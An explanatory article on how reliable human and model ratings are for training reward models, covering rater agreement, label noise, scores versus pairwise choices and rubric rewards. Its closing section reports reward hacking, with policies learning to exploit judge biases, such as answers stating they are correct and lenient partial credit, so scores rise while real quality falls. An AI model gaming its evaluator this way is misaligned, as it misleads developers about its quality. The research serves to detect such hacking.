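How much raters agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts decided whether a piece of work met one narrow criterion at a time. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared the quality of several pieces of work from their own occupation, taking over an hour per comparison on average. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems.

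Three other sources cover ordinary chatbot answers. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports how well raters agreed on helpfulness scores before and after its creators' quality checks. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement on preferences in two datasets, including HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report agreement for HelpSteer3-Preference after discarding outlying ratings. All three sources use weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from the other sources.

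| Source | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Does this work meet the criterion? | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better? | 71% | Not given |
| Lv and colleagues | Which research report is better? | 71.4% | 0.412 |
| *Diverging Preferences* | Which answer is better, and by how much? | Not given | 0.268 and 0.389 (weighted) |
| *HelpSteer2* | How helpful is this answer? | Not given | 0.465, then 0.706 after checks (weighted) |
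| Wang and colleagues | Which answer is better, and by how much? | Not given | 0.890 after filtering (weighted) |

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time in 2022. In the same year, researchers and raters agreed on only 63% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. Experts in 2025 and 2026 agreed about as often as InstructGPT's raters, but the experts' comparisons were probably harder. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports and kept the best two for each question, because a model learns little from an obviously bad report. Pairs that are close in quality make good training data, but raters agree on them less often.

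Agreement of 71% is less worrying if the raters' errors are independent. Raters would agree this often if each picked the more popular report 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71), and a majority of three such raters would pick it about 92% of the time. But the same 71% could arise if everyone agrees on 42% of the pairs and picks at random on the other 58%, where a majority vote would be meaningless. Three ratings per pair are not enough to distinguish these cases, because both would produce three-way agreement on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% that Lv and colleagues found.

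The 0.890 from HelpSteer3-Preference describes only the ratings that survived filtering, so it is little guide to how reliable a new rating from one of these people would be. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points. If five raters chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the closest three ratings would give perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker on the real scale, which had six steps, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment for the high agreement. *HelpSteer2*'s rise from 0.465 to 0.706 is also ambiguous. At least two people reviewed each rating, and they may have corrected mistakes or moved unusual opinions towards the usual one.

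### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Agreement between people does not show whether each person had an opinion before being asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters have no such opinion, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who showed in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no view and answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

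Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds:

- **No real attitude.** The rater has no preference but must click something. They recommend excluding these ratings or giving them less weight.
- **A preference constructed on the spot.** The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at that moment, so different wording can produce a different view. The rating contains some information, but it may not carry over to other contexts.
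- **A measurement artifact.** The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- **A genuine preference.** The rater holds a real view, though it may not be fully settled. These ratings are suitable for training.

A single rating doesn't show whether the rater has a settled view, so one proposal is to ask again under different conditions. A rater can judge the same item on another day, judge a reworded version, see the two answers in the opposite order, or judge other items that involve the same value. Someone with a settled view should pass all of these tests, but so would someone who has settled on the wrong meaning of a term. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while measuring different things. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison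 of how groups respond to each item.

They applied the first test to PRISM, in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers out of 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated twice, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 (20%). In 44 of these, the prompt, the answer and the model were all exactly the same. The researchers sorted the 44 by kind:

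| Kind | Cases | Example of one person's scores for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| No real attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 |

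It's hard to see what opinion could produce those three scores for a greeting. But the 25 cases are 57% of the 44 contradictions the researchers selected, not 57% of all ratings. The researchers also sorted the contradictions using their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They assumed that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they put all 18 contradictions about greetings and other generic content in the first category. Boredom is a simpler explanation for some cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Those checks exclude the laziest raters, but ordinary raters can still have lapses. A rater's score for a greeting may also depend on which other answers they have just seen.

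For the wording test they used PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words:

| Request | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
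| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Across three pairs of prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent, 71% of people kept their two scores within 15 points of each other. One person gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Whether the security prompts are equivalent is debatable. One version specifies that the flaws will not be exploited and the other asks for detailed steps, so a careful rater could reasonably score them differently.

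Raters were almost equally inconsistent about the reactor and the app. For the app, their swings cancelled out in the average, so more raters can fix the problem. For the reactor, the swings did not cancel out, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn that one phrasing of a dangerous request is 15 points less harmful than another.

### Should developers remove inconsistent raters?

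Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, but their detailed results support smaller numbers. If the reported figures were right, deciding whose ratings to keep would matter as much as most decisions about the training algorithm.

The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated majority votes by groups of five raters. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two changes, but neither filter alone would change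 that many verdicts.

A bigger problem is how PluriHarms measured consistency. It has no repeated items, so it compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose one rater gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30. This rater counts as perfectly consistent because their ratings don't vary within a theme. Another rater reads each prompt closely and, in both themes, gives scores from 20 for the mildest to 100 for the most severe. This rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes, so they look random. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to severe, so the filter could remove some of the most discerning raters. The result shows that the choice of raters changes the labels, but it doesn't show that the excluded raters were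 unreliable.

Filtering out inconsistent ratings might also silence people with legitimate minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether a rater's age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion or psychological traits predicted inconsistency and found almost no relationship, so their filter would be unlikely to exclude one demographic group. They acknowledge that filtering can discard valid ratings as well as noisy ones, and suggest giving doubtful ratings less weight as a gentler option. They leave open whether either step improves a reward model.

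This is only a partial answer, because people who share a minority view may not belong to the same demographic group. In the paper's results, the less consistent raters found the prompts less harmful. Removing those raters would remove much of the more permissive opinion, whatever groups they belonged to.

Li and colleagues start from the opposite position, that disagreement about harm is information developers should keep. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Safety models also predicted ratings better when adapted to individual raters. But these traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Some of the disagreement clearly reflects who the raters are, but most of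 it remains unexplained.

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a person's background can predict how strict they are without predicting how erratic they are. Filters therefore need to distinguish raters who disagree with other people from raters who disagree with themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 raters use screen readers and always prefer answers without tables. A filter that removes people who often disagree with the majority would remove all 20, and the chatbot would learn to use tables. The 20 would stay if the filter instead removed people who contradict their own earlier choices.

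Many datasets filter out examples on which raters disagree with each other, because checking for this doesn't require anyone to rate the same item twice. For example, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, discarded 15% of their examples because three raters' preferences conflicted. That is defensible for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per item, but it means the benchmark doesn't test models on questions where people disagree.

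Filtering out raters who contradict themselves is fairly inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They put the minimum at 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which seems low. If someone repeats 14 of 20 choices, their true consistency could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A test that small can catch someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale, but it is too imprecise for deciding which of two ordinary raters to drop.

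### What wrong labels do to the reward

Some errors will survive any filter. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give a formula for their effect. If a fraction $p$ of people truly prefer A, and a label flips with probability $\varepsilon$ before anyone records it, the share of labels that favour A is

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If 90% of people prefer A to B and 20% of labels flip, then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the recorded labels favor A. A reward model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these labels learns a reward difference of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, instead of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

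| True preference for A | Preference in the labels | True reward difference | Learned reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still gets the higher reward in every row, so with enough data, a system that only had to pick the best answer would be unharmed. But flipped labels shrink the differences between rewards, and they shrink the largest differences most. With 20% of labels flipped, even the most obvious preference can't look stronger than 80%. A near-unanimous objection to a dangerous answer should count 11 times as much as a mild preference about style, but in the learned rewards it counts less than six times as much. Smaller differences also weaken training overall if developers leave the penalty for straying from the original model unchanged.

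Besides carelessness, ratings can be noisy because some raters find small differences hard to see. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this by halving every difference in quality, which turns 90% correct labels into 75%. Randomly flipping 20% of labels has almost the same effect, but the two kinds of noise differ on obvious pairs. When 99% of people should prefer A, random flips leave 79% of labels correct and halved differences leave 91%. A developer could therefore include some very easy comparisons. Frequent mistakes on those suggest that raters are being careless, in which case better training in subtle distinctions won't help much.

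More data can make up for random flips. For close preferences, flipping 20% of labels shrinks the better answer's lead to 60% of its true size, so it takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to detect the lead with the same confidence. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, and the results still followed the trend its theory predicts for clean labels, though less tightly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with 25% of labels replaced by random ones averaged 0.80 on RewardBench, a standard test. The average was 0.72 with 75% random labels and 0.53 with 100%, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. A random label still favours the right answer about half the time, so replacing labels does less damage than reversing them. Scores held up better on safety judgements than on difficult chat questions,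 presumably because the right choice was clearer.

Test scores can fail to show the harm from flipped labels, however, as they did when Wu flipped 10% of them. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce the trained model's win rate by 30%.

Real errors also cluster in certain kinds of pairs. Xu and colleagues expect more of them when answers are long, hard to read or close in quality, and propose estimating a separate flip probability for each pair. Wu tested an extreme version of this clustering by reversing 30% of labels, either on the clearest pairs or on the closest ones. Reversing the clearest pairs changed a small reward model's preferred answer in 23% of cases, compared with 40% when the closest pairs were reversed. Every close pair had the wrong label in the second test, so collecting more of the same data would only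 have strengthened the error.

More ratings from similar people would not close the 15-point gap between the two reactor prompts either. Noise can also give a bias more influence. As Wu reversed more labels, the reward model relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were wrong, which left the labels with no information about quality.

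### Scores or choices?

Developers often ask people to choose between two answers rather than score each one, because they expect the choices to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same 33 graduate students judge the same 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in both formats. In one, they scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer, or neither, and recorded how much better it was. Two students judged each pair.

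Choices were no more reliable than scores. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices that included strength of preference. When Dsouza and Kovatchev reduced both to A, B or no preference, two students agreed 54% of the time with scores and 59% with choices.

The formats also gave different results for the same person. A student's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' choices agreed. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and reversals made up about 12% of cases. Most pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format did not do so in the other, so few pairs were inherently ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and choices may measure related but different things. They may be right, but the students did the two tasks at different times and never repeated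 either one, so some of the 40% mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, inconsistency was 32% when people repeated the same choices after three days. The instructions also left "quality" undefined on purpose in the student study, which probably lowered agreement in both formats.

If scores and pairwise choices are similarly reliable, their other differences matter more. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for scores. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information and requires the rater to look at two items, while a score on a four-level scale can provide two bits from one item. Scores can also show that both items are bad.

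The disadvantage of subjective ratings is that people use scales differently. Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate clips of two simulated robots and let them choose how many levels to use, which ranged from 4 to 12. Some people put just one clip in one of their levels, and people often gave different ratings to clips that had about the same simulator score. These ratings shouldn't be pooled without adjustment, because a 4 is the top mark on one person's scale and a poor one on another's.

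Their method, R4, avoids this by using only the order of one person's ratings. At each training step, it takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions, and measures the error as the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the person's levels. If the person's levels for three clips are 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Robots trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than those trained with an earlier method that needs fixed boundaries between levels. However, a clip alone in its level appears in every training step, so a mistake in rating it could have a large effect.

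The eight people reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them made pairwise choices, so this doesn't show that scoring is easier than choosing. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings, so they never had to combine different people's scales, but a chatbot developer with thousands of raters does. Converting each person's scores to ranks would help, but it would also erase real differences in answer quality when one rater saw mostly good answers and another saw mostly bad ones. Example items can define the ends of a scale, as Li and colleagues did with a question about the weather at 0 and a request about child trafficking at 100, but raters must still decide what a 50 means.

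Pairwise choices avoid the problem because a generous rater and a harsh one can both prefer the same answer. The choice alone doesn't show whether that answer is acceptable, but a yes-or-no question would, and would take the rater a few extra seconds.

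## Do separate ratings for each criterion give a better signal?

A pairwise choice or an overall score doesn't show what the rater liked or disliked about an answer. Developers can find out by asking raters to score each criterion in a rubric separately and recording each score. Separate ratings are easier to check and reuse, but not always more accurate. In the most direct comparison so far, practising lawyers identified better legal work far more reliably when they chose between two documents than when they scored each one against a rubric.

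### From criteria to a reward

A person or a model first writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. A person, a model or a program then scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of the scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts that have different numbers of criteria.

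Suppose a chatbot writes two new answers about descaling a kettle:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct quantities of vinegar and water | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the user to rinse the kettle | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Is easy to follow | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.7** |

If the developer had stored only the two totals, C and D would look equally good, and the developer wouldn't know how to improve either. The full record shows that C needs clearer writing and D needs a line about rinsing. The developer can also change the weights later without having anyone rate the answers again. If users complain that their tea tastes of vinegar, doubling the weight on rinsing to 6 gives C a reward of 10/13 (0.77) and D a reward of 7/13 (0.54).

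The policy doesn't benefit directly from this detail, because training usually uses only the total. With the original weights, GRPO would give C and D the same advantage. Only the developer learns that one answer lacks a safety step, and has to act on it.

Weighted averages also let minor strengths offset a serious fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe starting dose is about 150. An answer that recommended the full 780 could still earn 10 of the 22 positive points: 5 for the formula, 3 for using the patient's details and 2 for interpreting a test result.

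Developers can prevent this by treating some criteria as essential. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train AI agents with rubrics in which breaking one strict rule gives the agent a penalty score for that whole area of behaviour. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) use criterion scores to build pairs of preferred and rejected answers about images. An answer can be the rejected one only if it fails an essential criterion or earns just partial credit on at least two. Developers couldn't apply either rule with overall scores alone.

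### From fixed rules to a rubric for every prompt

Rating one rule at a time predates today's rubrics. For Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, raters judged whether replies broke particular rules, such as a ban on threats, and a model trained on those judgements supplied part of the reward. In Fine-Grained RLHF, a method from 2023, people marked the errors in an answer and labelled each by type. Separate reward models then covered different types of error, and some gave rewards partway through the answer. Unlike a rubric for the whole answer, these earlier rewards help with credit assignment, which means working out which parts of the answer raised or lowered the reward.

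*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt. Many developers now use a different rubric for each prompt. HealthBench, for example, tests models on 5,000 medical conversations using about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote for them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes developers using them for open-ended questions and for maths problems, where a rubric can penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

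Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of reward by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions from HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every case. Some of the rewards used reference answers, which are trusted answers to the same questions.

| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Its own overall opinion | 23.9% |
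| Its overall opinion after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria from a model that had not seen the reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria from doctors | 34.8% |
| Criteria from a model that had seen the reference answers | 35.9% |

Criteria clearly helped, even without a stronger model's knowledge to draw on. Those that GPT-4o-mini wrote without reference answers still led to a score of 32.7%. The scores for the doctors' criteria and the best model-written ones differed by about one point, which is too little to rank them, especially since what appears to be the same set-up scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper.

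However, these results are not evidence for separate scores, because the judge read all the criteria and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. When Gunjal and colleagues had the judge score each criterion and added up the results with fixed weights, the trained models did slightly worse overall. Developers might therefore choose different methods depending on whether they want the best reward or the fullest record. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to grade the finished models, so some of the improvement could come from learning that judge's scoring preferences. The rubrics produced smaller gains on a multiple-choice science test, where those preferences don't affect the score.

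### Who writes the criteria and who gives the scores?

People often call all of these methods "rubric-based", although the human contribution differs a great deal. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people with legal training write criteria, used rules or a model to score answers, and then asked people to check the resulting preferences.

| Work | Who writes the criteria | Who or what gives the scores |
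|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Clinicians | A model |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Models, or clinicians in one test | A model |
| Loye and colleagues | A model | Programs, except for judging refusals |
| Yu and colleagues | Several models | A model, which scores each answer three times |
| Huang and colleagues | Legal annotators | Rules or a model |

Programs are the most dependable scorers when a criterion is easy to check. Loye and colleagues can test automatically whether an agent called a forbidden tool or passed it unsafe information. On four safety tests, training with their rubric cut Qwen3-8B's average risk score from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler reward that mostly checked whether the model had refused or used only safe tools. The agent's score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The rubric's advantage was much smaller with the larger Qwen3-14B,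 which had a risk score of 24.8% with the rubric and 26.4% with the simpler reward.

Model scorers are more flexible. Yu and colleagues started with a model that averaged 81.14 on three tests of questions about images. Training it on pairs selected with a rubric raised the average to 82.69, whereas training it on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered the average to 75.82. The rubric presumably helped because a model can misread an image and still give the right answer.

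But models may weigh criteria differently from people. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared software developers' choices with those of 13 AI judges and found eight criteria that the judges weighted significantly more or less than the developers did. In chat answers to programming questions, for instance, the judges favoured longer explanations and the developers favoured shorter ones.

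None of the five projects in the table had people score the answers criterion by criterion, so the results can't show whether human raters judge better with or without a rubric.

### What happened when lawyers tried both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work with both methods. The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting questions for a client interview and revising a contract clause. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Some criteria took points away for faults such as invented facts.

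The researchers needed a measure of quality that did not depend on either rating method, so they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions of each piece of work. The prompt set the level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance together. A lawyer with 30 years' experience checked that the differences between versions resembled those in the work of junior lawyers.

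For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one at each level. The lawyer either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs, then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the output with the higher intended quality | 0.669 | 0.542 |
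| Median time per assessment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

In the rubric column, the output with the higher total wins, and a tie counts as half a win. Pairwise choices did better on both measures, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero (0.494 to 1.021 for rank correlation and 0.067 to 0.186 for win rate). The advantage was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, whose win rates were 0.557 with pairwise choices and 0.506 with rubrics. Eight AI models that did the same assessments also had higher win rates with pairwise choices.

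### Why 0.908 against 0.150 exaggerates the difference

Win rates from the same judgements show a much smaller advantage for pairwise choices than the rank correlations do, so the sixfold difference in rank correlation does not mean that lawyers were six times as accurate when they made pairwise choices. The gaps differ partly because the two measures use different scales. A rank correlation runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, while a win rate runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing. Rescaled to run from -1 to 1, the win rates would be 0.338 and 0.084.

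Most of the remaining difference comes from pooling. The win rate treats every judgement separately, but for the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels. They used the Bradley-Terry formula for choices and average totals for rubrics.

Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each judgement is right only 54.2% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time. The real results were similar. Pooled choices put 83% to 97% of pairs in the intended order, depending on the levels compared, and pooled rubric scores did so for 53% to 60%. Mistakes also have a large effect when there are only three levels, since swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

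The rank correlation is therefore more relevant to a benchmark that collects many opinions on each task, while the win rate is more relevant to a developer who gets one opinion per pair, as is common in training. Adding raters will not correct a rubric whose criteria favour the wrong output on average.

### Did the lawyers just prefer longer documents?

The excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of comparisons, the output with the higher intended quality was also longer, so someone could have had a nearly perfect win rate by always picking the longer document without reading either.

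Yang and colleagues investigated this by asking 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent output in each pair stayed the same, but the model wrote a new version of the weaker output that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Suppose that length adds $L$ to the excellent output's win rate when it is longer and subtracts $L$ when it is shorter, while its other qualities add $Q$ in both cases:

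$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives 0.133 for $L$ and 0.070 for $Q$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share unrelated to length. Length isn't purely a bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten outputs may have improved in other ways as they grew.

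With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. But the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and the lawyers did not score the lengthened outputs with rubrics. Length could also explain some of the time saved, since two minutes is very little for reading two legal documents. However, each output appeared in two comparisons, so lawyers had often read some of the text already.

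Another limitation is that Yang and colleagues raised or lowered all six qualities together to create the three levels, whereas a real memo might be thorough but unclear. When they mixed the qualities, GPT-5.4 still did better with choices, but no lawyers took part in that test. The study covered only American commercial practice. It also used only the rubrics that Harvey supplied, and better ones might have closed some of the gap. The researchers did not train a model on either kind of rating. Choices were better at recovering one intended order, which is a reason to expect them to give better training data in similar work, but does not prove that they would.

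### Qualities that nobody listed

The rubrics may have done so poorly because individual criteria rarely separated outputs of different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared such outputs on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent outputs beat intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lost in 10.5%. In five rubrics that they examined more closely, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those were about completeness.

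A capable model will mention most of the required points even when its prompt asks for intermediate work. A checklist that awards a point for discussing a termination clause may give the same point to a memo that only mentions the clause and one that explains how the other side will try to use it. Experienced lawyers can recognise a persuasive argument or a sound strategy without being able to list its features in advance. Raters may also change their criteria as they grade, so a list that seemed complete at the start can prove incomplete.

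Rubrics work better when someone can anticipate how answers will differ. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria helped AI judges of every size to tell good medical answers from worse ones, and helped small judges most. They had made the worse answers by altering good ones. If an edit removes a warning about a drug interaction, the edited answer will fail a criterion that requires that warning. The differences between the legal outputs were spread over the whole document, so an overall comparison suits them better.

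### When one impression colours every score

Even a complete list of criteria is of limited use if raters cannot judge each one separately. In the halo effect, a person's overall impression of something influences their ratings of its individual qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the original definition to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920.

Averaging scores across criteria does not remove halo errors, in which a rater's opinion of one quality affects their scores for others. If a rater dislikes an answer's tone and takes one point off each of five criteria, the average also drops by one point, just as if they had taken one point off a single overall score. Unrelated mistakes on the five criteria would partly cancel out if some scores were too high and others too low.

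Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested for this halo effect by asking crowdworkers to check AI-written texts for ten kinds of error. The model had written some of the texts in response to a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Raters were told to judge accuracy regardless of the request. They correctly marked the mismatched texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They did not report more repetition or bad formatting, so the halo effect applied to only some criteria.

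This weakens the main argument for per-criterion records. A developer who saw those ratings might spend weeks improving the model's factual accuracy when its fault was answering the wrong question. Faults often occur together in poor answers, which can't explain the pattern here because the mismatch was the only known fault in these texts.

A confident tone can have a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a sample. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes a similar mistake, confusing fluency with truth, as a halo effect.

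Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score, and texts that seemed more assertive tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Training on overall scores could therefore make a model more assertive. Adding a separate score for accuracy would not fully solve the problem, since a confident tone distorts that score too. It would be safer to have someone look up the facts.

Models that replace human raters also show the halo effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model rated descriptions of businesses. Scores were about 13 percentage points higher when an added sentence named Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer than when it named someone unknown.

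However, the halo effect is a poor explanation for the rubric results in JudgmentBench. If lawyers' overall impressions had influenced their criterion scores, the rubric totals should have been closer to the lawyers' preferences, which mostly followed the intended order. The narrow criteria probably limited how much overall impressions could affect the scores. Broad criteria such as "well reasoned" would capture more of what lawyers value, but would also be more open to the halo effect.

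### How models exploit rubrics

A flaw that hardly matters when a rubric is used to compare finished models can become serious in training, because the policy keeps searching for answers that score well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but the policy can learn to increase $B$. For example, a judge may favour long answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that its judge could give high scores to answers that included a statement that they were correct. The judge also often gave full marks to every answer to a prompt. The rubric then gives GRPO no training signal, because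 every answer's score equals the average.

Mahmoud and colleagues separate mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with model-written criteria. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models checked the results without influencing training.

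Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge's scores didn't reveal the problem because they kept rising. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

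The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, as if it had passed a kettle answer that gave the quantity of vinegar but not of water. In the second, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in the third, for a related point in place of the required one. Both judges made these errors in about the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made roughly seven times as many. Limiting each criterion to a single point, as Yu and colleagues do, should prevent many errors of the first kind.

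A better judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on five qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
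|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | -0.85 |
| Overall quality | -1.02 |
| Relevance | -1.10 |
| Conciseness | -2.91 |

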